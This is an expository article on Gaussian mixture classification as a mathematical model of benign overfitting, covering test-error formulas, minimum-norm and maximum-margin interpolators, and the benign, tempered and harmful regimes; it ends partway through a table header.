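# Gaussian mixture classification as a model of generalisation and benign overfitting

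## The two-cluster model and the puzzle it is used to study

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. A training algorithm builds the rule from labelled examples, but the rule is useful only if it also works on new inputs, an ability called generalisation. Gaussian mixture classification is a simple mathematical version of this task in which the inputs come from two round clusters of points and the classifier has to tell which cluster a point belongs to. Theorists study it because it reproduces a surprising behaviour of large neural networks, which can fit every label in their training data, including wrong ones, and still predict well.

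The training error of a classifier is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong. Its test error is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same source. A classifier overfits when it learns chance patterns in the training set that do not hold for new examples. A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than training examples, and it interpolates when it fits every training label exactly. Statisticians long regarded interpolation as a warning sign. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a well-known textbook as saying that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

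In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and replaced the training labels with random ones unrelated to the images. They then trained standard image networks on the result without changing the training settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on both the random and the true labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78%, about chance level for ten classes, after training on random ones. These runs used neither data augmentation nor weight decay, two common safeguards against overfitting. Adding both raised the test accuracy with true labels only to 89.05%.

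Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels, which is closer to the two-cluster model. The networks generally still fitted every training label, and test error climbed steadily towards 90% as the corrupted share grew. They were evidently using the remaining signal while memorising the corrupted labels. Not every run reached a perfect fit, as AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

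Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the experiment undermines an earlier explanation, that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the enormous family of possible classifiers. A small, simple family could not have fitted random labels, so the training error on them should have been high. They regard the puzzle as unresolved. Most current answers hold that training tends to find "simple" solutions among the many that fit, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem ties this sort of simplicity to good prediction. They also prefer the name "benign interpolation", since "overfitting" already implies harm. Most of the literature still says "benign overfitting" and uses "overfitting" for any exact fit of noisy labels, harmful or not.

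A model with a known data distribution avoids the dispute over simplicity, because one can calculate the test error of any trained classifier.

### The model

To generate one example, toss a fair coin to choose y, which is either +1 or −1, and set

x = yμ + z.

Here μ is a fixed list of p numbers, and z is noise made up of p independent draws from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Inputs with y = +1 scatter around the point μ, and inputs with y = −1 scatter around −μ. The training label ỹ equals −y with probability η and y otherwise, where η is below one half. The algorithm receives n such pairs (x, ỹ), without μ or the true labels y. The signal is ‖μ‖, the distance from the origin to each centre in units of the noise's standard deviation.

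*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) writes the model in this form but also allows non-Gaussian noise. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) calls the model canonical and lets the noise be stronger in some directions than in others. Most of what follows needs only the plain version, with equal noise in every direction.

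The model is easy to draw when p = 2. If ‖μ‖² = 10 and μ lies on the horizontal axis, at about (3.16, 0), the data form two round clouds of dots whose centres are 6.3 units apart. Nearly all the dots in each cloud lie within three units of its centre, so the vertical axis separates the clouds almost perfectly. If the dots are coloured by recorded label and η = 0.1, the right-hand cloud is blue with about one red dot in ten, and the left-hand cloud is red with about one blue dot in ten. When ‖μ‖² = 1, the centres are only two units apart and the clouds merge into one, while at ‖μ‖² = 36 there is a wide empty strip between them.

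In that drawing no straight line can put all the stray colours on their recorded side, but this changes in high dimension. Suppose there are n = 100 points in p = 10,000 dimensions, with η = 0.1, so that about ten labels are wrong. A linear classifier uses a weight vector w to predict the sign of ⟨w,x⟩, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Fitting all the labels means finding w with ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ = ỹᵢ for every training point, which is a system of 100 equations in 10,000 unknowns. It has a solution whatever the labels are, provided that the 100 inputs are linearly independent, as random Gaussian inputs are with probability one. A linear classifier can therefore fit random labels as easily as the deep networks tested by Zhang and colleagues. Buna and colleagues stress that a flat boundary separates the training data even though none separates the underlying distribution.

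These classifiers have a boundary through the origin. Many classifiers used in practice add a constant, the bias term, which shifts the boundary. In the two-cluster model, the boundary should pass through the origin because of the symmetry. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) reports that when noise is equal in all directions, adding a bias term does not change the threshold for benign overfitting.

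### The exact test error

Fix a weight vector w and draw a new example that played no part in training. The classifier identifies the cluster correctly when y⟨w,x⟩ is positive, and substituting the definition of x gives

y⟨w,x⟩ = ⟨w,μ⟩ + y⟨w,z⟩.

The first term is a fixed number. The second is a weighted sum of independent normal draws, so it is normal with mean 0 and variance ‖w‖². Multiplying by y makes no difference, because the distribution is symmetric. The second term divided by ‖w‖ is therefore a standard normal draw, and the classifier picks the wrong cluster exactly when this draw falls below −⟨w,μ⟩/‖w‖. The probability of this is e = Φ(−⟨w,μ⟩/‖w‖), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. Φ(t) is 0.5 at t = 0, about 0.159 at −1, 0.023 at −2 and 0.001 at −3.

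Flipped labels come on top. The prediction disagrees with the recorded label if the classifier picks the wrong cluster and the label is intact, which has probability e(1 − η), or if it picks the right cluster and the label is flipped, which has probability (1 − e)η. Adding the two gives

test error = η + (1 − 2η) Φ(−⟨w,μ⟩/‖w‖).

Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, prove the Φ formula for noise with any covariance Σ, replacing ‖w‖ with √(wᵀΣw). Buna and colleagues state the identity for label flips. Hashimoto and colleagues use a slightly looser bound, η + (1 − η)e, which is enough to study whether the error tends to η.

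The ratio ⟨w,μ⟩/‖w‖ equals ‖μ‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and μ, so it depends on the 10,000 coordinates of w only through that angle. The table gives the test error at η = 0.1 for several levels of alignment between w and μ.

| Signal ‖μ‖² | Cosine 1 | Cosine 0.5 | Cosine 0.2 | Cosine 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.347 | 0.437 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.146 | 0.311 | 0.500 |
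| 36 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.500 |

Misalignment between the classifier and μ reduces accuracy less when the signal is strong. At ‖μ‖² = 36, a weight vector 60 degrees away from μ (cosine 0.5) is about a tenth of a percentage point less accurate than a perfectly aligned one. At ‖μ‖² = 1, the same angle reduces accuracy by twelve points.

### Error that no classifier can avoid

The column for cosine 1 is the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier, linear or not, can reach. The ratio of the two clusters' densities at x is exp(2⟨μ,x⟩), which exceeds 1 exactly when ⟨μ,x⟩ is positive, so the best guess at the cluster is the sign of ⟨μ,x⟩. Since fewer than half of the labels flip, this is also the best guess at the recorded label. The best classifier is thus linear, with w pointing along μ, and its error is η + (1 − 2η)Φ(−‖μ‖).

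The Bayes error has two unrelated causes, cluster overlap and label flips. Cluster overlap is the chance that the noise carries a point across the boundary, and it depends only on the signal: 0.159 at ‖μ‖² = 1, about 0.0008 at 10, and one in a billion at 36. It falls exponentially in the squared separation once the clusters are far apart, and approaches one-half, the error rate of pure guessing, for very weak signals. *The interplay of signal-to-noise ratio and variance misspecification in Gaussian mixtures* (2026) establishes this pattern for mixtures more generally. Label flips keep the error from falling below η, here 0.1, however strong the signal. Together they give Bayes errors of about 0.227, 0.101 and 0.100 at the three signal levels.

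Some papers measure error against the recorded labels and others against the true clusters. At ‖μ‖² = 10, the best classifier has an error of 0.101 against the recorded labels and 0.0008 against the true clusters. Buna and colleagues point out that the excess over the Bayes error converts exactly between the two, with the excess against the recorded labels equal to 1 − 2η (here 0.8) times the excess against the true clusters.

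Label flips also make it surprising when a classifier that fits every training label generalises well. If η were 0 and the signal strong, such a classifier would fit only correct labels, and its success would be expected. With η = 0.1, it must also fit about ten false labels in every hundred.

### Which interpolating classifier training finds

When there are more dimensions than points, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training labels. By the formula above, some have errors near the Bayes error and others have errors near 0.5 or worse. The training algorithm determines which one is found, and the theory focuses mainly on two solutions.

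The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest w for which ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ = ỹᵢ at every training point. It equals Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ỹ, where the rows of the matrix X are the training inputs and ỹ is the list of their recorded labels. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces a penalty called the loss. It converges to this interpolator if it starts from zero and the loss is the squared difference between output and label.

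The maximum-margin classifier separates the two labels with the widest gap. Formally, it is the shortest w for which ỹᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 at every training point. The distance from the boundary to the nearest point is then 1/‖w‖, so the shortest w gives the widest gap. The points that attain equality are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. This classifier also fits every label, but ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ only has to match the sign of ỹᵢ and have absolute value at least 1, rather than equal ỹᵢ exactly.

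In practice, classification usually relies on the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−ỹ⟨w,x⟩)), averaged over the training set. This loss never reaches zero, and once w separates the data, scaling w up always lowers it. The loss therefore has no minimum, and gradient descent drives the weights to infinity. Only the direction of w affects predictions, however, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier. The result holds for any linearly separable training set, any starting point and any sufficiently small step size.

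This happens because the logistic loss behaves like exp(−ỹ⟨w,x⟩) for large outputs, so each training point's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially in its output ỹ⟨w,x⟩. As w grows, the points nearest the boundary come to outweigh all the others, and the updates become positive combinations of those points alone. The accumulated weights take the same form. This form, together with the requirement that all other points lie further out, is the optimality condition for the maximum margin. Researchers call this preference for a wide margin the implicit bias of the algorithm, because no term in the loss explicitly rewards it.

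The convergence is slow. Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps the weights equal log t times the maximum-margin solution plus a remainder that, for almost all datasets, stays bounded. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t, which is still about 1/14 after a million steps. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam change the bias, and Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that convergence to the maximum margin fails for losses whose tails are too heavy.

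In high enough dimension, the maximum-margin classifier and the minimum-norm interpolator coincide because every training point becomes a support vector. The maximum-margin classifier then satisfies ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ = ỹᵢ at every training point, so it is an interpolator. Since every interpolator meets the maximum-margin constraints, the shortest vector is the same in both problems. Muthukumar and colleagues found this coincidence in a related model, and Wang and Thrampoulidis proved it for the two-cluster model with flipped labels when p exceeds constant multiples of n log n, n‖μ‖² and n‖μ‖√(log 2n). For n = 100 and p = 10,000, these three quantities are at most about 460, 3,600 and 1,400, so the condition is plausible, but the theorem does not guarantee it because the constants are unspecified. In their simulations with n = 50 and clean labels, the maximum-margin classifier did slightly better at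 small p, and the two error curves met as p grew. The coincidence is useful because the minimum-norm interpolator has a general formula and the maximum-margin classifier does not.

### Why researchers use this model

In this model, the test error of any linear classifier has a one-line formula, which reduces a question about generalisation to a question about an angle. The signal, the dimension, the sample size and the flip rate can each be varied separately, whereas with photographs an experimenter can corrupt labels but cannot easily move the classes further apart while holding all else fixed. Even a linear classifier can fit false labels exactly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes logistic regression, which is one such classifier, as a neural network with a single neuron and no activation function.

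Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give two reasons for starting from a linear case. They wanted to show that uniform convergence, a standard proof technique, breaks down for overparameterised classifiers, and this is most telling in the simplest classifier, where one would least expect it. They also point to results showing that, under some conditions, a network converges to a linear model on a high-dimensional transformation of its input as its width grows. They offer their example only as a source of intuition about the mechanism, not as a model of such networks. The example closely resembles the two-cluster model, with two class centres in a few noise-free coordinates, many other coordinates of pure noise, and no flipped labels.

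Muthukumar and colleagues instead draw the input first, from a single Gaussian, and then set the label to the sign of a linear function of the input, again with some labels flipped. Wang and Thrampoulidis note that only the direction of the signal vector matters in this model, whereas its length also matters in the two-cluster model because it determines the distance between the classes.

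## How a classifier can memorise its training data and still find the signal

A linear classifier that fits flipped labels has to use the noise in the training inputs, because only noise distinguishes a flipped point from a correctly labelled one in the same cluster. Its accuracy on new inputs depends only on the angle between w and μ, so memorising does harm only by turning w away from μ. How far w turns is easy to calculate in high dimension, because the noise vectors of different training points are nearly orthogonal and the classifier can fit each label with little effect on the others.

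### Noise vectors are nearly perpendicular

The squared length of a noise vector z is the sum of the squares of p standard normal draws. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean p and standard deviation √(2p). For p = 10,000, the squared length is 10,000 ± 141, so the length is 100 ± about 0.7.

The inner product of two independent noise vectors is a sum of p terms with mean 0 and variance 1, so its typical size is √p = 100. Dividing by the two lengths gives a typical cosine of 1/√p = 0.01, which puts the angle within about half a degree of a right angle. A training set of 100 points contains 4,950 pairs, and even the least perpendicular pair usually has a cosine of only about 0.04. The cosine between a noise vector and μ is also about 0.01, whatever the length of μ.

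These small overlaps could add up over many training points, but 100 points are too few for that. The training noise vectors span only 100 of the 10,000 dimensions, so on average 1% of a new noise vector's squared length lies in their span.

### The interpolator to leading order

Suppose, as an idealisation, that the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular to one another and to μ, that each has squared length exactly p, and that exactly ηn labels are flipped. The shortest weight vector that fits the data then has one part along μ and one along each noise vector:

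w = aμ + Σ cᵢỹᵢzᵢ.

Any component in another direction would lengthen w without changing its output on a training point. Let s = ⟨w,μ⟩ = a‖μ‖², and let tᵢ be +1 if label i is intact and −1 if it is flipped. The output on training point i, multiplied by its recorded label, is

ỹᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ = tᵢs + cᵢp.

Interpolation requires tᵢs + pcᵢ = 1, so cᵢ = (1 − tᵢs)/p. For a correctly labelled point, the coefficient is (1 − s)/p, because the shared part along μ already contributes s. For a flipped point, it is (1 + s)/p, because the shared part contributes −s and the point's own noise must cancel this as well.

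Only s remains free, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the one whose s makes w shortest. Adding up the squared lengths of the perpendicular parts gives

‖w‖² = s²/‖μ‖² + (n/p)(1 − 2s(1 − 2η) + s²).

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s = (1 − 2η) · n‖μ‖²/(n‖μ‖² + p).

In terms of the signal ratio κ = n‖μ‖²/p, the minimising value is s = (1 − 2η)κ/(1 + κ). It is positive because a little weight along μ reduces the coefficients of the 90 correctly labelled points and increases those of only the ten flipped ones. The effect on length is small. At ‖μ‖² = 10, a vector with no part along μ would have squared length 0.0100, and the best choice, s = 0.073, reduces that to 0.0094. The shortest solution therefore has a positive component along μ, even though the minimisation does not use test error.

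By the formula for test error, what matters is r = ‖w‖/s:

r² = 1/‖μ‖² + (n/p)(1 − 2s(1 − 2η) + s²)/s²,

test error = η + (1 − 2η)Φ(−1/r).

Substituting s and collecting terms gives a form that separates the sources of misalignment:

r² = [ p/(n‖μ‖⁴) + (1 + 4η(1 − η))/‖μ‖² + 4η(1 − η)n/p ] / (1 − 2η)².

At ‖μ‖² = 10 the three terms are 1.56, 0.21 and 0.006, and sum to 1.78. The cosine between w and μ is 1/(r‖μ‖), or about 0.24. Nearly all the misalignment comes from the term p/(n‖μ‖⁴), which would be present even with clean labels. Whether overfitting is benign or harmful depends on which term dominates.

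This is a simplified calculation, because real noise vectors are slightly correlated. In the running example the correlations change individual coefficients cᵢ by about 10%, but s and ‖w‖ sum over all the points and most of these changes average out. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, when p is large enough, r² has the order of

[ p/(n‖μ‖⁴) + 1/‖μ‖² + ηn/p ] / (1 − 2η)²,

which is the same expression up to constant factors. They also work out the exactly perpendicular case with equal noise lengths, and their values there agree exactly with the ones above. Their version describes w, suitably rescaled, as a weighted average of two vectors: the maximum-margin classifier for the clean points alone and the one for the flipped points alone. The flipped points' share of the weight is close to η when κ is small and rises towards one half as κ grows. In the running example at ‖μ‖² = 36, the ten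 flipped points carry about 15% of the weight.

### Why memorised labels barely affect new inputs

The table splits the classifier's output into the shared part, s, and the memorising part. Outputs on training points are multiplied by the recorded label, so the two parts sum to 1. The shared part is then +s on correctly labelled points and −s on flipped points.

| Signal ‖μ‖² | Shared part s | Memorising part, correctly labelled point | Memorising part, flipped point | Memorising part, new input (typical size) |
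|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 1.008 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.073 | 0.927 | 1.073 | 0.094 |
| 36 | 0.212 | 0.788 | 1.212 | 0.084 |

On a training point, the memorising part supplies nearly all of the output. The inner product of the noise vector zᵢ with itself is ‖zᵢ‖² = 10,000, so the term cᵢỹᵢzᵢ, with cᵢ about 1/10,000, produces an output of about 1. A new input has fresh noise, whose inner product with each stored vector is only about 100 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Each of the 100 memorising terms then contributes about 0.01 with a random sign, so their sum is about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, compared with 1 if the signs all agreed.

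The shared part does not shrink in this way. It contributes s with the correct sign on every new input, because every input contains μ or −μ. At ‖μ‖² = 36 this contribution is about two and a half times the typical size of the memorising part's, and at ‖μ‖² = 1 it is less than a tenth. The memorising part can therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on the signal. In all three cases the memorising part makes up most of the length of w, which is why most standard generalisation bounds are vacuous in this model.

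Hashimoto and colleagues give a geometric account of the same effect. New inputs, multiplied by their true labels, lie close to a sphere of radius √p = 100 centred on μ, and the classifier's boundary passes at a distance 1/r from that centre, about 2.3 when ‖μ‖² = 36. In 10,000 dimensions, this leaves about 99% of the sphere's surface on the correct side, because almost all of the surface area lies within a few units of any plane through the centre. In three dimensions, a plane at the same distance from the centre of a sphere of radius 100 would leave only 51% on the correct side.

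### The averaging classifier

A much cruder classifier has almost the same structure. Multiply each training input by its recorded label and add up the results:

Σ ỹᵢxᵢ = (1 − 2η)nμ + Σ ỹᵢzᵢ.

The minimum-norm interpolator is also a sum of the terms ỹᵢxᵢ, but with weights cᵢ that can differ. (Its part along μ is Σ cᵢtᵢ = (n/p)(1 − 2η − s), and equating this with s/‖μ‖² gives the value of s found above.) With clean labels the weights are all equal, so to leading order the interpolator points in the same direction as the average. When some labels are flipped, the interpolator gives each flipped point (1 + s)/(1 − s) times the weight of a clean one, a ratio of 1.16 at ‖μ‖² = 10 and 1.54 at ‖μ‖² = 36.

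The average often fits the whole training set even though nothing in its construction asks it to. Its output on training point i, multiplied by the recorded label, is roughly

p + tᵢ(1 − 2η)n‖μ‖²,

plus random cross terms whose typical size is at least √(np) = 1,000. The term p comes from the point's own noise. For a flipped point at ‖μ‖² = 36, the total is about 7,100 with a standard deviation of about 1,100, so a wrong sign would take a deviation of more than six standard deviations. The average of 100 labelled inputs thus reproduces all ten false labels.

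This holds as long as p comfortably exceeds both (1 − 2η)n‖μ‖² and 2n log n. The first condition keeps the pooled signal from outweighing a flipped point's own noise, and the second keeps the cross terms from doing so, even at the point where they are most unfavourable. In the running example, the average starts to misclassify flipped points as ‖μ‖² approaches 100, whereas the minimum-norm interpolator fits them at any signal strength. Wang and Thrampoulidis note that ridge regression, which adds a penalty on ‖w‖², approaches the average in direction as the penalty grows.

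### From the sketch to a proof

The exact minimum-norm interpolator is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ỹ. The n × n matrix XXᵀ, called the Gram matrix, holds the inner products between all pairs of training inputs. If Z is the matrix whose rows are the noise vectors and y is the list of true labels, then X = yμᵀ + Z and

XXᵀ = ZZᵀ + ‖μ‖²yyᵀ + y(Zμ)ᵀ + (Zμ)yᵀ.

The rows of Z are nearly orthogonal, so ZZᵀ is close to p times the identity matrix. For n = 100 and p = 10,000, its diagonal entries are near 10,000, its off-diagonal entries are typically around 100 in size, and its eigenvalues lie roughly between (100 − 10)² = 8,100 and (100 + 10)² = 12,100. The remaining terms are built from only two vectors, y and Zμ, so their sum has rank at most two, and explicit formulas give the inverse of a matrix after a low-rank change.

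Replacing ZZᵀ with p times the identity and dropping Zμ leaves pI + ‖μ‖²yyᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which handles changes of rank one, then gives

(XXᵀ)⁻¹ỹ ≈ (ỹ − sy)/p,

with the same s as before. Entry i equals ỹᵢ(1 − tᵢs)/p, which is exactly the coefficient from the length-minimising argument.

The hard part of a rigorous proof is bounding the error of that replacement. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, assume clean labels and noise whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. They show that ZZᵀ differs from a multiple of the identity by at most a constant times n + √(np) when the noise is equal in all directions. The exact inverse also contains a complicated common factor, which they don't need to estimate because it cancels from the ratio ⟨w,μ⟩²/‖w‖².

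Flipped labels make the algebra harder, because the vector to be fitted, ỹ, no longer matches the vector y inside the Gram matrix. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that their proof then needs precise values of quantities such as yᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹y and ỹᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹y, not just their orders of magnitude.

### When every training point is a support vector

This analysis of the minimum-norm interpolator also applies to the maximum-margin classifier whenever every training point is a support vector, because the two then coincide. Muthukumar and colleagues first noticed this in plots of the two solutions for one-dimensional data expanded into sines and cosines, and then used it to analyse the maximum-margin classifier.

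Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020) prove in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* that every training point is a support vector exactly when ỹᵢβᵢ is positive for all i, where β = (XXᵀ)⁻¹ỹ. These βᵢ are the coefficients of the minimum-norm interpolator Σ βᵢxᵢ. The maximum-margin classifier has the same form and solves the same optimisation problem, with the added constraint that each coefficient must be zero or have the sign of ỹᵢ. If the interpolator's coefficients satisfy this constraint, they solve both problems.

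The same test can be stated by leaving one point out. Let w₋ᵢ be the weight vector of the minimum-norm interpolator fitted to the other n − 1 points. Then ỹᵢβᵢ is positive exactly when ỹᵢ⟨w₋ᵢ,xᵢ⟩ is below 1. If the other points already give xᵢ a margin above 1, an interpolator must bring it back to exactly 1, which takes a coefficient of the wrong sign. The maximum-margin classifier doesn't have to lower that margin, so the two solutions differ. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) applies the same test to kernel methods, which are linear classifiers on transformed inputs.

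In the two-cluster model this quantity is easy to estimate because w₋ᵢ is independent of point i. Given the other points, ỹᵢ⟨w₋ᵢ,xᵢ⟩ is normal with mean tᵢ⟨w₋ᵢ,μ⟩ and standard deviation ‖w₋ᵢ‖. For a correctly labelled point, this is about 0.07 ± 0.10 at ‖μ‖² = 10 and 0.21 ± 0.09 at ‖μ‖² = 36. Such a point would have to be more than eight standard deviations above its mean to reach 1, and a flipped point would have to be even further above its own. The leading-order calculation therefore implies that the two classifiers coincide in the running example, a question the theorem by Wang and Thrampoulidis left open.

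### How many dimensions this takes

When the labels have nothing to do with the inputs, the left-out output is centred on zero with a standard deviation of about √(n/p). The largest of n such draws is about √(2 log n) standard deviations, so it stays below 1 when p exceeds 2n log n, or about 920 for n = 100. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) proves that this threshold is exact for Gaussian inputs and fixed labels. As n grows, the probability that every point is a support vector tends to 1 if p is a fixed percentage above 2n log n and to 0 if it is a fixed percentage below. Hsu and colleagues had already shown that p well above n log n is enough for every point to be a support vector, and that p proportional to n is not. In the 2021 paper's simulations, with 400 trials per setting, the change occurred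 at about the same place for six input distributions.

The logarithm is needed only to make every training point a support vector. Hsu and colleagues quote an estimate by the physicists Buhot and Gordon that, when p is much larger than n, the share of points that are not support vectors is about √(2n/(πp)) · exp(−p/(2n)). At p = 10n that is about 0.2%, or two points in a training set of 1,000.

A signal affects clean and flipped labels differently. With clean labels, a strong signal brings s close to 1, so the other points alone nearly satisfy each left-out point's margin. The remaining gap is 1 − s = 1/(1 + κ), while the fluctuations are about 1/‖μ‖. Requiring the gap to exceed the largest of n fluctuations gives p > n‖μ‖√(2 log n). Wang and Thrampoulidis prove a condition of this form, p > Cn‖μ‖√(log 2n) for some constant C, together with p > 10n log n + n − 1 (about 4,700 for n = 100).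 They also tested how tight the signal condition is, using p = 1,500 and up to 150 cleanly labelled points. Stronger signals left fewer support vectors, and the curves for five signal strengths nearly overlapped when plotted against the ratio in that condition.

With flipped labels, s can never exceed 1 − 2η, so the gap never falls below 2η, however strong the signal. Label noise therefore makes the two classifiers more likely to coincide when the clusters are far apart. Even so, Wang and Thrampoulidis's theorem for flipped labels also requires p to exceed a multiple of n‖μ‖². This requirement comes from their method of proof, since Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the classifiers coincide for flipped labels with no upper limit on the signal. Their result instead requires p to be at least of order n²/η², which is about a million for n = 100 and η = 0.1. They also confirm that for clean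 labels the two classifiers can differ when the signal is very strong.

Hsu and colleagues use effective dimensions rather than the number of coordinates, which is the wrong measure when noise is stronger in some directions than in others. One effective dimension is the total noise variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. In one of their illustrations, with 32 training points and more than 32,000 sine and cosine features, all 32 points were support vectors when this effective dimension was about 22, but only 18 were when it was about 2.

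### Noise vectors of unequal length

Earlier proofs, including those of Cao and colleagues and of Wang and Thrampoulidis, relied on ZZᵀ being close to a multiple of the identity, which requires the noise vectors to be nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. Gaussian noise meets both conditions, but real inputs can vary widely in scale, for example when photographs differ in contrast.

The leading-order calculation suggests that the noise vectors need not have equal lengths. If zᵢ has squared length Lᵢ instead of p, interpolation requires cᵢ = (1 − tᵢs)/Lᵢ, and the squared length of the memorising part becomes Σ (1 − tᵢs)²/Lᵢ. As long as the flips are unrelated to the lengths, the formulas for s and ‖w‖ change only in that the average of 1/Lᵢ replaces 1/p. For example, if half of the noise vectors had length 100 and half had length 200, the formulas would hold with 16,000 in place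 of p.

Hashimoto and colleagues make this rigorous by rescaling. Dividing each noise vector, and the matching entry of y, by that vector's length leaves quantities such as yᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹y unchanged. The proof then requires only that the rescaled vectors be nearly perpendicular, and some control over averages of 1/Lᵢ. This extends the result to noise with a random overall scale for each point and to distributions with much heavier tails than a Gaussian's.

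The noise vectors still cannot be arbitrarily long. If a point is left out of training, the fluctuation in the classifier's output on it grows in proportion to the length of its noise. An exceptionally long input may therefore already lie beyond the margin set by the other points, in which case it is not a support vector.

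## Benign, tempered and harmful overfitting, and where each occurs

In the two-cluster model, an interpolating classifier can have any test error from nearly the Bayes error up to chance. This error depends on the ratio r = ‖w‖/⟨w,μ⟩, and the leading-order formula for r shows which combinations of n, p, η and ‖μ‖ make overfitting benign, tempered or harmful.

### Three outcomes, defined by a limit

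*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon et al., 2022) classifies learning methods by what happens to their test error as the training set grows. Let Rₙ be the expected test error after training on n examples, R* the Bayes error, and K the number of classes, so random guessing has error 1 − 1/K (0.5 with two classes). Overfitting is benign if Rₙ tends to R*, tempered if it tends to a value strictly between R* and 1 − 1/K, and catastrophic, or harmful, if it tends to 1 − 1/K.

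The one-nearest-neighbour rule is a standard example of tempered overfitting. It gives each new input the recorded label of the closest training point, so it fits every training label. Suppose the clusters lie far apart in a low dimension and η = 0.1. The closest training point then almost always comes from the right cluster, but its label and the new example's label are each wrong one time in ten. The two labels disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, however large the training set, while the Bayes error is 0.10.

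The terms benign, tempered and harmful describe a sequence of problems rather than a single trained classifier. A linear classifier in a fixed dimension p cannot keep fitting flipped labels once n is well past p, so p has to grow with n, and the outcome depends on how fast p and ‖μ‖ grow. Mallinar and colleagues prefer to keep the dimension fixed, as it is when someone collects more data of the same kind, and they point out that many proofs of benign overfitting hold only while n stays below the dimension. A proof of benign overfitting in the two-cluster model therefore applies to a series of problems of increasing dimension, and does not imply that more data from one fixed distribution would bring the error down to the Bayes error.

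The test error equals η + (1 − 2η)Φ(−1/r), so when the clusters move apart along the sequence, the behaviour of r determines the type of overfitting. Overfitting is benign if r shrinks to zero, tempered if r settles at a positive value, and harmful if r grows without limit.

### The running example

The table uses the formula for r with n = 100, p = 10,000 and η = 0.1. The last three columns give the error against the true clusters instead of the recorded labels.

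| Signal ‖μ‖² | Test error | Bayes error | Cluster error, trained with 10% flipped labels | Cluster error, trained with clean labels | Cluster error, best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.227 | 0.468 | 0.460 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 0.281 | 0.101 | 0.227 | 0.170 | 0.0008 |
| 36 | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ |

At ‖μ‖² = 1, the classifier performs close to chance. At ‖μ‖² = 10, its error is nearly three times the Bayes error, and at ‖μ‖² = 36 it is within one percentage point of the Bayes error. Another random training set would change the error at ‖μ‖² = 10 by a percentage point or two, mainly because the number of flipped labels varies around ten.

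The cluster columns show that flipped labels cause almost none of the cluster mistakes at ‖μ‖² = 1, where the classifier does nearly as badly when every label is correct. A hundred points in 10,000 dimensions give little information about the direction of such a weak signal. At ‖μ‖² = 36 the flipped labels make cluster mistakes about ten times as frequent, but these mistakes are so rare with correct labels that the test error hardly changes.

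### Interpolating clean labels

Many theorems about benign overfitting, including the 2021 result of Cao and colleagues, cover only the case η = 0. Cao and colleagues defend using the term "benign overfitting" here, arguing that a model is suitable for studying it whenever the Bayes error is above zero. Gaussian clusters meet this condition because they always overlap a little, so even the best classifier gets some points wrong, while an interpolator fits every training point.

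The stronger the signal, the fewer training points lie on the wrong side of the best boundary and have to be memorised. At ‖μ‖² = 1, about 16 of the 100 training points are on the wrong side. At ‖μ‖² = 10, fewer than one training set in ten contains even one. For noise of equal strength in every direction, the theorem by Cao and colleagues requires p to be at least of order n², and it guarantees a small error only when ‖μ‖ is well above (p/n)^(1/4). Together these conditions put ‖μ‖ above n^(1/4), so the expected number of points on the wrong side, nΦ(−‖μ‖), tends to zero as n grows. In the theorem's benign cases, a large training set therefore usually has no such points to memorise. The theorem explains why a linear classifier can generalise with far more dimensions than points, but not why it can tolerate wrong labels.

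### From weak signals to all signals

*Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (Chatterji and Long, 2021) proved the first guarantee of this kind for any finite n and p. It covers the maximum-margin classifier and allows for wrong labels. Three later papers widened its range. The table gives their results for noise of equal strength in all directions, omitting constant factors.

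| Result | Training labels | Dimension p at least | Signal covered | Test error exceeds η by at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
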